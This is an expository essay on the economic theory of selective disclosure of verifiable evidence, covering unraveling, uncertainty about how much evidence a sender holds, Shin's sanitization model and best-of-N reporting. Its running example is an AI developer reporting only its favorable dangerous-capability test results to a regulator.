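# Selective disclosure of favorable evidence when the sender holds many results

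## Verifiable evidence, full disclosure and the meaning of silence

Selective disclosure means showing some of the true evidence one holds and withholding the rest. Suppose an AI developer runs twenty tests to find out whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Six give reassuring results. The developer publishes those six accurately, with full details of the methods, and does not mention the other fourteen. Every sentence in the report is true, but a reader who assumes there were only six tests will think the model is safer than all twenty results suggest.

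Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, at first with salesmen and company managers in mind. In their terms, the *sender*, here the developer, holds evidence and wants to be judged well. The *receiver*, such as a regulator or a customer, reads what the sender discloses and acts on it. A result is *favorable* if it moves the receiver toward the action the sender wants. For a test of a dangerous capability, that is usually a low score.

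Evidence is *verifiable* when the sender can show it or withhold it but cannot fake it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025) use piano playing as an example in their survey of the theory, *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*. Someone who can play proves it by playing a sonata, but someone who cannot play has no way to prove that, because a good pianist can also bang on the keys at random. Similarly, a developer can prove that it has a test result by producing it, but nothing it could produce would prove that it has no others.

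*Skepticism* is the receiver's downward adjustment for what the sender did not show. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) explains that a rational receiver attributes an incomplete disclosure at least partly to the sender hiding something unfavorable. In an *equilibrium*, the sender discloses whatever serves it best given how the receiver reads reports, and the receiver reads reports correctly given what senders actually disclose. The receiver may still be badly informed, but its estimates are right on average.

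### The unraveling argument

In the simplest setting, the receiver's skepticism is enough to make the sender disclose everything. Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), as did Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

A seller has a product whose quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect the average quality and pay 3. Sellers of quality 4 and 5 would earn more by proving their quality, so they disclose. The average among the silent sellers then falls to 2, so the seller of quality 3 discloses too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the seller of quality 2 also discloses. Only the seller of quality 1 has no reason to disclose, so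 the buyer correctly concludes that a silent seller's quality is 1. This process is called *unraveling*. The steps need not happen over time, because a buyer and a seller who both think them through reach the final outcome at once.

The unraveling argument also applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that might hold anything from 0 to 100, and is not allowed to lie about the number. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", the buyer should expect exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven.

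Milgrom's proof covers a salesman who holds any number of pieces of data, N. The salesman can always show everything, so the report he prefers must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a buyer who reads reports correctly is right on average, so the estimates after the salesman's reports have the same mean as the estimates from the full data. Since the former are never lower than the latter, the two must be equal in every case. The salesman therefore hides nothing that bears on the purchase. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes the worst that the report allows.

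The unraveling argument also holds when N is large, provided the reader knows how many tests the developer ran and that the developer could have disclosed every result. If the developer ran twenty tests and published six, such a reader would assign the worst possible score to each of the fourteen missing results, so the developer would do better to publish them.

Grossman asked what a law that compels disclosure would add to a law against lying. If the argument holds, such a law would add very little, so it is important to know when the argument holds.

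### What the argument assumes

Unraveling rests on five premises.

1. The sender cannot fake evidence.
2. The receiver knows which way the sender leans, and so which results are the bad ones.
3. The receiver knows what the sender holds.
4. The sender can show everything it holds, at little or no cost.
5. The receiver draws the right inference from what is missing.

Each of these assumptions can fail. In assuming that sellers can't fake evidence, Grossman had in mind claims like the weight of a diamond, which a third party can check after the sale and the seller can back with a warranty. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world can't be checked or backed in this way, so a sensible patient treats it as silence.

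It is usually obvious which result the sender wants readers to see, but not always. A developer may want a regulator to see a low score on a hacking test and a customer who buys security software to see a high one. A reader who cannot tell which audience the developer had in mind does not know whether a high or a low score would be worse for the developer, and so cannot assume the worst about a withheld score.

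Disclosure costs prevent full disclosure in a more predictable way. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* works through the standard model, developed by Verrecchia and others in the early 1980s, in which the sender pays a fixed cost c to disclose. The sender then discloses only if its quality exceeds the receiver's estimate of silent senders' average quality by at least c. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and everyone below a threshold T stays silent. Silent senders then have an average quality of T/2. A sender at the threshold does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the bottom fifth of senders silent. Space or attention can also limit disclosure, as when a reader will look at only a few results, and this matters more for test reports than money does.

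Drawing the right inference from silence is hard. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) note in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* that most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it. In their laboratory games, receivers were not suspicious enough when senders stayed silent.

The unraveling argument also depends on a better impression always earning the sender a better response. Ben-Porath and colleagues show what happens when the receiver can only accept or reject. In the earlier example with five quality levels, an employer who must pay a fixed wage might find hiring worthwhile only for quality above 2.5. Average quality is 3, so if every candidate stays silent, the employer hires them all. The candidate of quality 5 then has nothing to gain from proof, and unraveling never starts. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. A regulator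 who can only permit or forbid a release is in much the same position as the employer.

The remaining premise, that the receiver knows what the sender holds, is stronger than I would have guessed from the proof.

Milgrom acknowledged that his model supposes the buyer can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested, without pursuing it, that one might instead let N, the number of results the seller has, be random and impossible for the buyer to verify. Grossman's apple buyers likewise know that the seller has counted the apples. Readers of a developer's test report rarely know how many results the developer has.

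### One result that may not exist

In the smallest departure, the sender holds either one result or none. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, introduced this idea to explain why managers withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager is withholding bad news or has no news. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, corrected and extended the analysis.

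Quality is again equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability p, the sender holds a result that reveals the quality exactly. With probability 1 − p, it has no result and, like the person who cannot play the piano, cannot prove this lack.

Full disclosure is now unstable. If every sender with a result disclosed it, silence would mean only that the sender had no result, and the receiver would estimate a silent sender's quality at the overall average, 0.5. A sender with a result of 0.1 would then gain by staying silent. Universal silence is also unstable, because a sender with a result of 0.9 would disclose it rather than be estimated at 0.5. In the stable outcome, senders disclose results above a threshold, x, and hide results below it.

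To find x, count the silent. Senders with no result make up 1 − p of all senders, and their average quality is 1/2. Senders who are hiding a result make up p·x, and their average is x/2. The receiver's estimate on meeting silence is the average over both groups:

[(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

A sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns x, and silence, which earns this estimate. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

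p·x²/2 + (1 − p)·x − (1 − p)/2 = 0

whose positive solution is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). The threshold is also the receiver's estimate of a silent sender.

| Chance that the sender holds a result (p) | Threshold, and estimate after silence (x) | Share of silent senders who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

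In every row, silence lowers the receiver's estimate below 0.5, but the receiver does not assume the worst. At p = 0.5 most silent senders have no result to show, so marking them all down to zero would be wrong on average. Senders with poor results benefit because the receiver cannot tell them apart from senders with none. Jiang, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on disclosure, calls this the benefit of the doubt. It also leads the receiver to underestimate senders with no result. At p = 0.5 their quality averages 0.5, but the receiver estimates it at 0.41, the same as for a silent sender with a result of 0.05.

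Smith points out that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest that any disclosure policy could justify, so a rational receiver cannot interpret silence more harshly. The disclosure threshold falls slowly as the receiver becomes more certain that a result exists, and unraveling is complete only when the receiver is fully certain. At 90% certainty, senders still hide results in about the bottom quarter of the quality range, and at 99% they still hide those in the bottom 9%.

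Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the threshold exists and is unique whatever the distribution of quality, so assuming a uniform distribution only simplifies the example. Rappoport extends the lesson about p to senders who may hold many kinds of evidence. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, a receiver who expects the sender to have more evidence responds less favorably to every message, whatever evidence the sender actually has. A developer therefore does better if outsiders believe that it tests very little. When a sender may hold many results, as in a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, the receiver has the same doubt about every result missing from the report.

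### Concealment and selection

In the one-result model, a disclosed result reveals quality exactly. Jiang observes that the reader there is skeptical only of silence. But when the developer has twenty tests, each is a noisy indication of how dangerous the developer's model is, and the reader has reason to doubt even the disclosed results.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, distinguish concealment from selection. Let N be the number of results the sender holds and K the largest number it can disclose. *Concealment* is showing fewer results than one could. *Selection* is choosing which results fill the available space. When K equals N, the sender can only conceal, as in the models above. When N is larger than K, as when a newspaper has limited columns or an advertiser can mention only some of a product's features, the sender can also select.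 Its report can then fill every available line and still be a poor sample of what it knows.

The two break different premises. In Dye's model, concealment survives because the receiver does not know what the sender holds. When the receiver knows N exactly, selection can mislead less and still destroy information, because a sender with room for six results cannot show twenty.

The opening example shows how much selection matters. Suppose the model is dangerous, so that each test has only a 30% chance of giving a reassuring result, independently of the others. If the developer ran six tests, the chance that all six would reassure is about 0.07%, so a report of six good results would be strong evidence of safety. If it ran twenty, the chance of getting at least six good results to publish is about 58%. The two reports could be identical. A reader who knows that there were twenty tests can discount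 the six results accordingly, but nothing in the report would lead other readers to suspect that any results were missing.

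## Hiding failures when no one knows how many results exist

The twenty tests in the last example all measured one thing, how dangerous the developer's model was. But often each result matters on its own. A company with ten projects is worth more for each one that succeeds. A model that cannot help with a cyberattack may still be able to help with a poisoning, and a regulator wants to know about both. A sender with many results of this kind can hide its failures one by one, as long as the receiver does not know which results exist.

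*Disclosures and Asset Returns* (Shin 2003) models such a sender, and *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin 2006) restates the model to study how share prices move after company announcements. A firm starts N projects, each of which succeeds independently with probability r. The manager must report to investors partway through, when some projects have finished and others have not, and knows each project's outcome by then with probability θ (theta). The manager can prove any known outcome and cannot fake one, but cannot prove that a project is unfinished. Investors know N, r and θ, but not how many outcomes the manager has seen, which can be anything from zero to N.

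In Shin's version, each success multiplies the firm's value by a fixed factor u, greater than 1, and a failure leaves the value unchanged. Counting successes instead makes the argument easier to follow and keeps the incentives the same, because the manager always wants investors to expect more successes.

Suppose a manager has ten projects. Each has a 50% chance of success, and there is an 80% chance that the manager knows any given outcome. The same numbers could describe a developer checking a model for ten separate hazards, where a success is a test that clears the model of one hazard.

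### Why full disclosure fails

If investors believed that managers disclose everything they know, they would assume that any project missing from a report is unfinished and has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a manager has five successes, four failures and one unfinished project. If the manager reports all nine results, investors expect 5.5 successes. If the manager leaves out the four failures, investors think five projects are unfinished and expect 7.5 successes. The manager therefore leaves out the failures, so the investors' belief that managers disclose everything is false.

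Any manager with at least one failure is tempted to hide it. In Shin's notation, investors who believe in full disclosure value a firm with s disclosed successes and f disclosed failures at u^s × (1 + r(u − 1))^(N − s − f). Leaving the failures out of the report raises the exponent from N − s − f to N − s, which raises the price. Full disclosure therefore cannot be an equilibrium as long as θ is below 1.

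### What investors make of a report without failures

Shin looks at the opposite strategy, *sanitization*, in which managers disclose every success they know of and no failures. Investors who expect this can value an undisclosed project by working out its chance of success. Suppose managers know the outcomes of 80 out of 100 projects, of which 40 succeeded and 40 failed. The other 20 are unfinished, and 10 of those will succeed. Managers disclose the 40 known successes. Of the 60 undisclosed projects, 10 will succeed, so investors give each one a one-in-six chance of success.

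The general formula comes from the same count. A share θr of all projects appear in reports as successes, which leaves 1 − θr missing. Successes that managers do not yet know about make up r − θr of all projects. The chance that a missing project succeeds is therefore

q = (r − θr) / (1 − θr)

which is about 0.17 in the example. Because the projects are independent, q applies to each missing project separately, however many successes the report contains. Investors who see s successes expect s + q(N − s) in total. In Shin's pricing version, they value the firm at u^s × (1 + q(u − 1))^(N − s). A report of five successes leads them to expect 5 + 5/6, or about 5.83.

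For sanitization to be an equilibrium, the manager must also want to follow it. If the manager withheld a success, investors would count that project as only one-sixth of a success, so the manager discloses every success. Disclosing a failure does not help either. In Shin's proof, investors react to a disclosed failure by assuming that the manager knows every outcome and that all the other missing projects failed too. The result does not require this assumption. Even if investors counted only the disclosed project as a failure and valued the other missing projects as before, they would expect 5 + 4/6, or about 5.67, successes, which is still less than the 5.83 they expect when the manager hides the failure.

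Unraveling stalls when no one knows how many results exist. A manager who has five successes and is still waiting on the other five projects wants to be distinguished from one who is hiding four failures, but cannot prove that the other five results do not exist yet. A manager with only one failure could not stand apart by admitting to it, because a manager with four could also admit to just one.

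Other equilibria exist besides sanitization. Shin notes that investors may treat a particular report as the mark of a bad firm and set a low price for any firm that makes it. Every manager who can avoid that report then does, so only those with no alternative make it, which justifies the low price. Shin sets these cases aside in favor of sanitization, which is simpler, but describes it as a caricature of how managers use their discretion, since accounting principles call for caution in presenting good news. The caricature is useful because it shows how much managers can hide even when every investor understands their strategy.

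### Right on average, wrong about each sender

Managers who report five successes may know very different things about the other five projects. With the numbers above, they divide up as follows.

| Hidden failures | Unfinished projects | Share of managers reporting five successes | Successes the manager expects | Successes investors expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 13% | 5.0 | 5.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 33% | 5.5 | 5.83 |
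| 3 | 2 | 33% | 6.0 | 5.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 16% | 6.5 | 5.83 |
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 7.0 | 5.83 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.4% | 7.5 | 5.83 |

The managers' own expectations, weighted by these shares, average 5.83, so investors make no systematic mistake. But they overestimate a manager who is hiding four failures by a third of a success and underestimate one who is hiding nothing by 1.67 successes, the largest error in the table. Managers with four hidden failures outnumber those with none by 80 to 1, so the investors' estimate is closer to what the first group expects.

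Being more suspicious would not help them, because the six kinds of manager submit identical reports, so any further discount would apply equally to all six.

If each success doubles the firm's value (u = 2, starting from a value of 1), the errors are much larger. Investors price both firms at about 69, but the firm with four hidden failures is worth 48 on average and the firm with five unfinished projects is worth 243.

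A regulator reading a developer's report on ten hazards also has to decide how to respond. If the developer has found four dangers and not disclosed them, the regulator should demand fixes. If five tests are unfinished, the regulator should wait for the results. An estimate of 5.83 safe areas out of ten is an accurate average, but it doesn't help the regulator choose between these responses.

### As the sender becomes better informed

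As in the one-result model, skepticism grows with the chance that a result exists, here θ. In the next table, r stays at 50% and the report stays at five successes out of ten.

| Chance that the manager knows an outcome (θ) | Missing projects that are hidden failures | Chance of success investors give a missing project (q) | Successes investors expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.33 | 6.67 |
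| 0.8 | 67% | 0.17 | 5.83 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.09 | 5.45 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.01 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 5.00 |

The top row is only a reference point, since a manager who never knows anything could not report five successes. The unraveling argument holds again in the bottom row. Investors correctly assume that every missing project failed, so they learn everything the manager knows even though the manager never mentions a failure.

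Between these extremes, a higher θ makes reports more informative on average, but it also makes investors more pessimistic about the rare manager with nothing to hide. A manager who really is waiting on five projects expects 7.5 successes whatever θ is. Investors expect 5.83 if θ is 0.8, and only 5.05 if it is 0.99. The average error is small at 0.99 because such managers are almost nonexistent.

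In practice θ rises with time. When Shin extends the model to a series of reports, the chance that the manager knows any given outcome grows from one report to the next. A missing result therefore counts more against the sender in later reports. A reader who knows when testing began and how long it usually takes can better judge how suspicious to be of an omission.

### Known checklists and unknown pools

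Hiding failures is much harder when the receiver knows that particular results exist. Buyers know that every new car has a fuel consumption figure. If a brochure gives the braking distance and trunk size but omits fuel consumption, buyers can assume that the figure is bad. The unraveling argument then applies to each item separately, so every maker prints its fuel figure, regardless of what the brochures show about brakes.

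According to *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), a decision maker may be able to extract all the information from a single sender if they reason strategically, know which variables matter and know what the sender wants. If the decision maker lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition among senders is not generally enough to bring out all the information, though it can be when the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed.

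For the item-by-item argument to work, investors must know not only the list of projects but also that each result exists by the time of the report. Shin's investors know about all ten projects, but they cannot tell a failed project from an unfinished one.

A reader with no list of the results is in a weaker position still, because they cannot even count what is missing. Dye and Finn (2007), in *Equilibrium Voluntary Disclosures when Firms Possess Random Multi-Dimensional Private Information*, study a seller who receives a random number of pieces of information about an asset. Buyers know that the seller always has at least one piece, so they know that a silent seller is withholding something. Disclosure is free, and fraud rules prevent the seller from lying. The seller still sometimes discloses nothing, and what it withholds is not always the worst it could have had. If buyers knew the number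 of pieces, the seller would disclose everything. The seller can therefore stay silent because buyers don't know how much it has, whereas the sender in the previous section's one-result model could stay silent because it might have had nothing.

Readers can infer less from a missing result when the pool of possible results is more open-ended. Shin also considers a limiting case with a very large number of projects, each very unlikely to succeed, as in a laboratory that tries thousands of compounds. Investors then add the same number to the successes the manager discloses, however many there are. If they expect five successes in all and θ is 0.8, they add one. Counting the missing projects doesn't help them, because nearly all the projects would be missing from any report.

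When the receiver doesn't know how many results exist, an additional favorable result can even make the receiver more pessimistic. Suppose a developer has tested a model for either 6 or 20 hazards, with equal probability, and each test has a 50% chance of clearing the model. Each failed test means a danger to the public. The regulator assumes the developer publishes every success and hides every failure, and it sees six successes. The chance of getting exactly six is 1.6% with 6 tests and 3.7% with 20, so the regulator concludes that there were probably 20 tests and expects about ten hidden failures. If the developer had published only five successes, 6 tests would have been more likely than 20, and the regulator would have expected only about three hidden failures.

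A developer that ran 6 tests and passed them all would therefore do better to withhold one success, so publishing every success is no longer an equilibrium. Shin raises a related worry that when investors do not know θ, a long list of successes suggests to them that the manager sees many outcomes early, which gives them more reason to suspect the projects missing from the list. A manager who sees few outcomes might hold back some successes to show that he sees few. Shin shows that sanitization survives if investors are only slightly unsure about θ, but leaves open whether it can break down when they are very unsure.

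This kind of doubt may also hurt an honest sender. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), a sender publicly commits to one experiment and can then run others in private. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many others the sender can run, and the sender could gain by picking among them, the sender does worse than if it could commit to running only the first.

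### When one result casts doubt on another

So far, investors have learned nothing about other projects from a disclosed success, but results are often linked. In a 1994 model by Shin, which Jiang sets out in lecture notes, a series of tests measures one quantity at different levels. Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and test j shows whether the value is at least j. The manager sees each test's result with probability θ and discloses only the passes, so the report amounts to a statement such as "the value is at least 3".

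Naive investors who see a pass at level 3 think the manager has disclosed everything, so they consider values of 3, 4, 5 and 6 equally likely and expect 4.5. Skeptical investors notice that a manager whose firm was worth 6 would have had three chances to report a higher pass. If θ is 0.5, they put the probability that the value is exactly 3 at 53%, compared with 25% for naive investors, and they expect about 3.7. A pass at level 3 is better news than silence, but it also draws attention to the missing passes at levels 4, 5 and 6.

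Results can also be linked when they concern separate attributes but the sender is likely to have obtained them together. Take a product with two attributes, each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and a buyer who pays their expected sum. First suppose that the seller learns each attribute independently, with probability 0.5. The threshold from the one-result model then applies to each attribute, so the seller discloses any result above 0.41. A seller with results of 0.8 and 0.05 discloses only the 0.8. The buyer values the undisclosed attribute at 0.41 and pays 1.21 for a product worth 0.85.

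Now suppose that a single laboratory study measures both attributes, and that there is a 50% chance that the seller commissioned it. If the seller shows the 0.8, the buyer knows that the study took place, and so assumes the worst about the other result. The seller therefore receives 0.8 for showing one result, or 0.85 for showing both. If it stays silent, the buyer cannot tell whether there was a study. Silent sellers are those with no study, whose products are worth 1 on average, and those whose results add up to less than some threshold t. Setting t equal to the average value among silent sellers gives t + t³/6 = 1, so silence brings the seller about 0.885. This is more than it would receive for showing either one result or both, so it hides the 0.8 along with the poor result.

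Buyers can also become suspicious of one attribute because of what a seller discloses about another, even when the two are unrelated. Bertomeu's *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale* examines two attributes that the seller learns independently, as in the case with separate thresholds above. Using those thresholds is one of many equilibria. Suppose buyers decide that a seller who discloses only the second attribute, with a value in a certain range, must be hiding something very bad about the first. Sellers in that position then prefer to disclose nothing, so buyers never find out that their suspicion was unfounded. The average quality of silent sellers also rises, because some with good results have joined them, and this shifts the thresholds everywhere else.

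Pae solved a model of this kind in 2005, with a manager who may hold up to two signals and can disclose one without the other. Bertomeu objects that Pae's results for the case in which the manager may have no information describe only one of a continuum of equilibria. To choose among them, Bertomeu supposes that a seller can reject the going price and make a binding offer, which a buyer accepts if it is worth accepting from all the sellers who would gain by making it. When the two attributes are unlinked, only the equilibrium with separate thresholds survives this test. This is a good reason to expect separate thresholds for unrelated attributes, provided buyers reason about unexpected offers in this way. The suspicion in the laboratory example remains, because it rests on a correct inference about what the seller holds.

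The date of a disclosure can also affect what the receiver infers about a missing result. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2012) models a manager, such as one at a drug company running trials, who receives results at times that investors cannot observe. There are two periods and two equally important signals, and in each period the manager may learn any signal not yet learned. If the manager has disclosed only one signal by the end, the price in the equilibria studied is at least as high after a late disclosure as after an early one, and strictly higher for sufficiently good signals.

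Investors expect a higher value for the missing signal after a late disclosure than after an early one. After an early disclosure, the manager may have learned the missing signal at any time and hidden it because it was too low to raise the final price. After a late disclosure, the manager may instead have held only the missing signal in the first period. The manager would have disclosed a moderately low value then, having nothing better to show, so investors can rule out such values in that case. Those values are below the average that investors expect, so ruling them out raises the average.

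### What it means to expect more evidence

Several of these examples depend on how much evidence the receiver thinks the sender has. With only one possible result, this belief is a single probability, but with many results of different kinds, it is harder to say which of two receivers expects more evidence. For example, a prosecutor may have DNA, a witness, both or neither, and one juror may think DNA is more likely while another thinks a witness is.

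Rappoport settles this by comparing pairs of cases in which a sender in one could pass for a sender in the other by withholding something. A prosecutor with DNA and a witness can pass for one with only a witness. A prosecutor with only DNA cannot. One juror expects more evidence than another if, for every pair of the first kind, that juror considers the fuller case relatively more likely. Formally, let f and g be the probabilities that two receivers assign to the possible sets of evidence. Then f expects more evidence than g if

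f(t) × g(t′) ≥ f(t′) × g(t)

whenever a sender who holds t could pass for one who holds t′. The definition places no restriction on the relative likelihood of DNA alone and a witness alone, because neither can pass for the other. Nor does it matter whether the additional evidence is good or bad for the sender.

Under this definition, as noted earlier, a receiver who expects more evidence is more skeptical of every message, whatever the receiver's preferences. The converse also holds for two receivers who consider the same sets of evidence possible. If one is at least as skeptical as the other in every case and under all preferences, that receiver must expect more evidence.

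Raising θ in Shin's model is a change of this kind because it multiplies the odds of holding one more result, relative to holding one fewer, by the same factor in every case. The fall in q is therefore an instance of Rappoport's theorem. Raising the chance that the sender is honest and discloses everything has the opposite effect. Readers then judge a partial report less harshly, which also benefits a strategic sender.

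A reader who expects more results on average may still be less suspicious of a sender who shows only one. Suppose one reader thinks the sender has no results with probability 40%, one with probability 20% and two with probability 40%. A second reader puts these probabilities at 30%, 30% and 40%, and so expects more results on average (1.1 rather than 1.0). But when the sender shows one result, the reader's suspicion depends on how likely it is that there is another. The first reader considers two results twice as likely as one, while the second considers them only a third more likely. A sender who shows a single result may therefore prefer the second reader, who expects more results on average.

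These comparisons matter to lawyers because lawyers can influence who sits on a jury. Rappoport cites Shelton, Kim and Barak, who found in 2009 that jurors who knew more about forensic science were less likely to convict on the same evidence. This is known as the "CSI effect", after the television series about crime laboratories. One explanation, from Rappoport's theorem, is that a juror who thinks laboratories can test almost anything will wonder why the prosecutor has shown so little. A prosecutor should therefore prefer jurors who expect investigations to produce very little evidence, even if this one produced a lot.

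Rappoport gives an example in which this is not obvious. Someone committed a crime between 8 and 11 in the morning. Witness A was at the scene only around 8, and may say they did or did not see the defendant commit the crime. If A is the only possible witness, a prosecutor presents a positive identification and hides a negative one. If the prosecutor presents no witness, a juror who expects more evidence thinks it more likely that the prosecutor is hiding a negative statement, and so is less willing to convict.

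Now add witness B, who was at the scene only around 11 and whom investigators can look for only after A has given a statement. One positive identification helps the prosecutor, but if there are two, the court throws the case out because the witnesses put the same crime at different times. When a prosecutor presents only A's identification, the juror has to consider that B may have made one too. In Rappoport's equilibrium, this suspicion is strong enough that a prosecutor who has only A's identification presents nothing, just like a prosecutor who has both or neither.

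A juror who expects more evidence now has two conflicting reasons to revise their view of a silent prosecutor. The prosecutor is more likely to have A's identification rather than nothing, which favors conviction, but also more likely to have both identifications rather than A's alone, which counts against conviction. Rappoport proves that the unfavorable effect is always at least as strong as the favorable one, so the prosecutor cannot gain from facing a juror who expects more evidence.

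## Publishing the best few of many noisy results

Shin's manager can disclose every success, and each success adds to the firm's value. Many senders can disclose only a few of their results, and often all the results concern the same question. A company may have tested a product fifty times to find out whether it works but have room on the package for only three results. If buyers know how many tests the company ran, they can't mistake a hidden result for one that doesn't exist, but they still see only the results the company chose.

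Let each test give the product a grade from A to D. A good product tends to get better grades, but a bad one sometimes gets an A. Farina and colleagues use these chances:

| Grade | Chance if the product is good | Chance if it is bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 4.5 |
| B | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| D | 10% | 45% | 0.22 |

A grade's likelihood ratio is its probability if the product is good divided by its probability if the product is bad. A buyer who sees one grade picked at random multiplies the odds that the product is good by this ratio, so an A turns even odds into 4.5 to 1. Milgrom calls one result more favorable than another if it leads to a higher estimate whatever the receiver believed beforehand, and proves that this happens exactly when its likelihood ratio is higher.

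### Showing the K best

The seller holds N grades, can show up to K of them, and wants buyers to think the product is good. If buyers assume that the seller shows its K best grades, they conclude that no hidden grade is better than the worst one shown. If the seller shows fewer than K, they conclude that every hidden grade is a D.

Given these beliefs, the seller can't do better than to show its K best grades. Suppose a seller has room for two grades and holds an A, a B, a C and seven D's. If it showed the A and the C, buyers would lower their estimate, both because they would count a C in place of the B and because they would conclude that the other eight grades were no better than C. Leaving out a D makes no difference, because buyers assume an empty space means a D.

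Milgrom described this equilibrium in 1981. Farina and colleagues prove that it exists for any N and K in a slightly different setting, where there are finitely many grades, the seller also knows whether the product is good, and buyers don't see which test produced which grade. Ties complicate the proof because a buyer who sees one A has to consider that several hidden grades may also be A's. The proof relies on affiliation, which means roughly that the product's quality and its ranked grades tend to be high together. Learning that any of the ranked grades is higher therefore never lowers the estimate of quality.

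In another equilibrium, no seller discloses anything, because buyers would take any grade, even an A, as a sign of a bad product. In the unraveling argument, a seller of the best quality could escape such suspicion by proving that quality. Here a bad product could earn even a full set of A's, so no set of grades can rule out the buyers' suspicion. In other equilibria, sellers fill only part of the space, or they show grades in a pattern that makes them meaningless. The latter pattern is odd because, with two tests, room for one grade, and buyers who distinguish only A's from lower grades, sellers of bad products who hold an A must show it 3.7 times as often as sellers of good products who hold one.

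Farina and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring that a more favorable report always lead to a higher estimate. Every equilibrium that meets this requirement has the same outcome as showing the K best results.

### What a top grade is worth

Suppose a seller can show only one grade and buyers start with even odds. A seller who takes N tests has at least one A to show with probability 1 − (1 − a)^N, where a is the chance of an A on a single test.

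| Tests (N) | Good products with an A to show | Bad products with an A to show | Belief that the product is good after an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 0.60 |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 0.50 |

An A is strong evidence if the seller ran only one test, but when sellers run fifty tests each, almost every seller has an A, so seeing one barely changes what buyers believe about the product. Buyers can't tell from the package how many tests the seller ran.

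Lower grades become more informative as the pool of tests grows. With a single test, a B slightly raises the belief that the product is good, to 0.56. With ten tests, a best grade of B lowers that belief to below 0.01.

### More space and larger pools

The changes in what an A means and what a B means have opposite effects. In what Farina and colleagues call the imitation effect, a larger pool gives sellers of bad products more chances to find a top grade, so more of them look like sellers of good products. In the revelation effect, a larger pool makes a poor report harder to excuse, so the sellers who still have to make one reveal that their products are bad.

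To see which effect wins, Farina and colleagues measure *informativeness*, the correlation between the truth and the receiver's estimate. It is 1 if the receiver always learns the truth and 0 if the reports tell it nothing. The theory, which they went on to test in the laboratory, predicts these values for the grades above:

| Space | N = K | N = 10 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
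| K = 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.24 |

More space always helps the receiver when N stays the same. A buyer who sees the three best grades knows at least as much as one who sees only the best, because the buyer can ignore the other two. More tests also help if the seller can show every result, since buyers see more evidence and none is left out.

When K stays the same, a larger pool can help at first. With room for three grades, informativeness rises from 0.70 to 0.85 as N goes from 3 to 10. With only three tests, 9% of good products get three A's, so most reports are mixed and hard to interpret. With ten tests, 90% of good products have three A's to show, compared with 7% of bad ones, so the best three of ten separate good products from bad ones better than three random grades do. With room for one grade, informativeness also rises at first, reaching 0.59 at N = 4 (not shown in the table), which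 is higher than with one test or with ten. Fishman and Hagerty found in 1990 that a larger pool can either raise or lower informativeness when results have only two possible values.

As N grows, the imitation effect eventually dominates. At N = 50, 89% of bad products have three A's to show. If a bad product has any chance of an A, a large enough pool will contain K A's, and every seller will send the same perfect report. Farina and colleagues prove that informativeness then falls to zero for any fixed K.

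A limit on how many results the sender can show can therefore leave receivers knowing less than doubt about whether a result exists does. In the one-result model, receivers learned the truth whenever the sender's result was good enough to disclose. Here buyers know how many tests there were and reason correctly, but they learn almost nothing when they see only one of fifty grades.

### Scores without a ceiling

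Letter grades have a maximum, so when a sender has many to choose from, every report is at or near it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that scores with no upper limit behave differently. It compares a receiver who sees a random score with one who sees the best of k scores and knows it is the best. In one of its examples, the French *agrégation*, an examination for teachers, candidates draw two subjects and choose which to be examined on. Whether an examiner would learn more by choosing the subject at random depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

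Suppose each score is the product's quality, 0 or 1, plus random noise. A buyer accepts the product if the score is above some cutoff, and sets the cutoff so that 31% of bad products get through. The table gives the share of good products that the buyer rejects.

| Noise | One random score | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31% | 9% |
| Gumbel | 37% | 37% |
| Exponential | 16% | 35% |

With normal (bell-curve) noise, the buyer does much better seeing the seller's best score than a random one. With exponential noise, which is never negative and has a long upper tail, the buyer makes more than twice as many mistakes.

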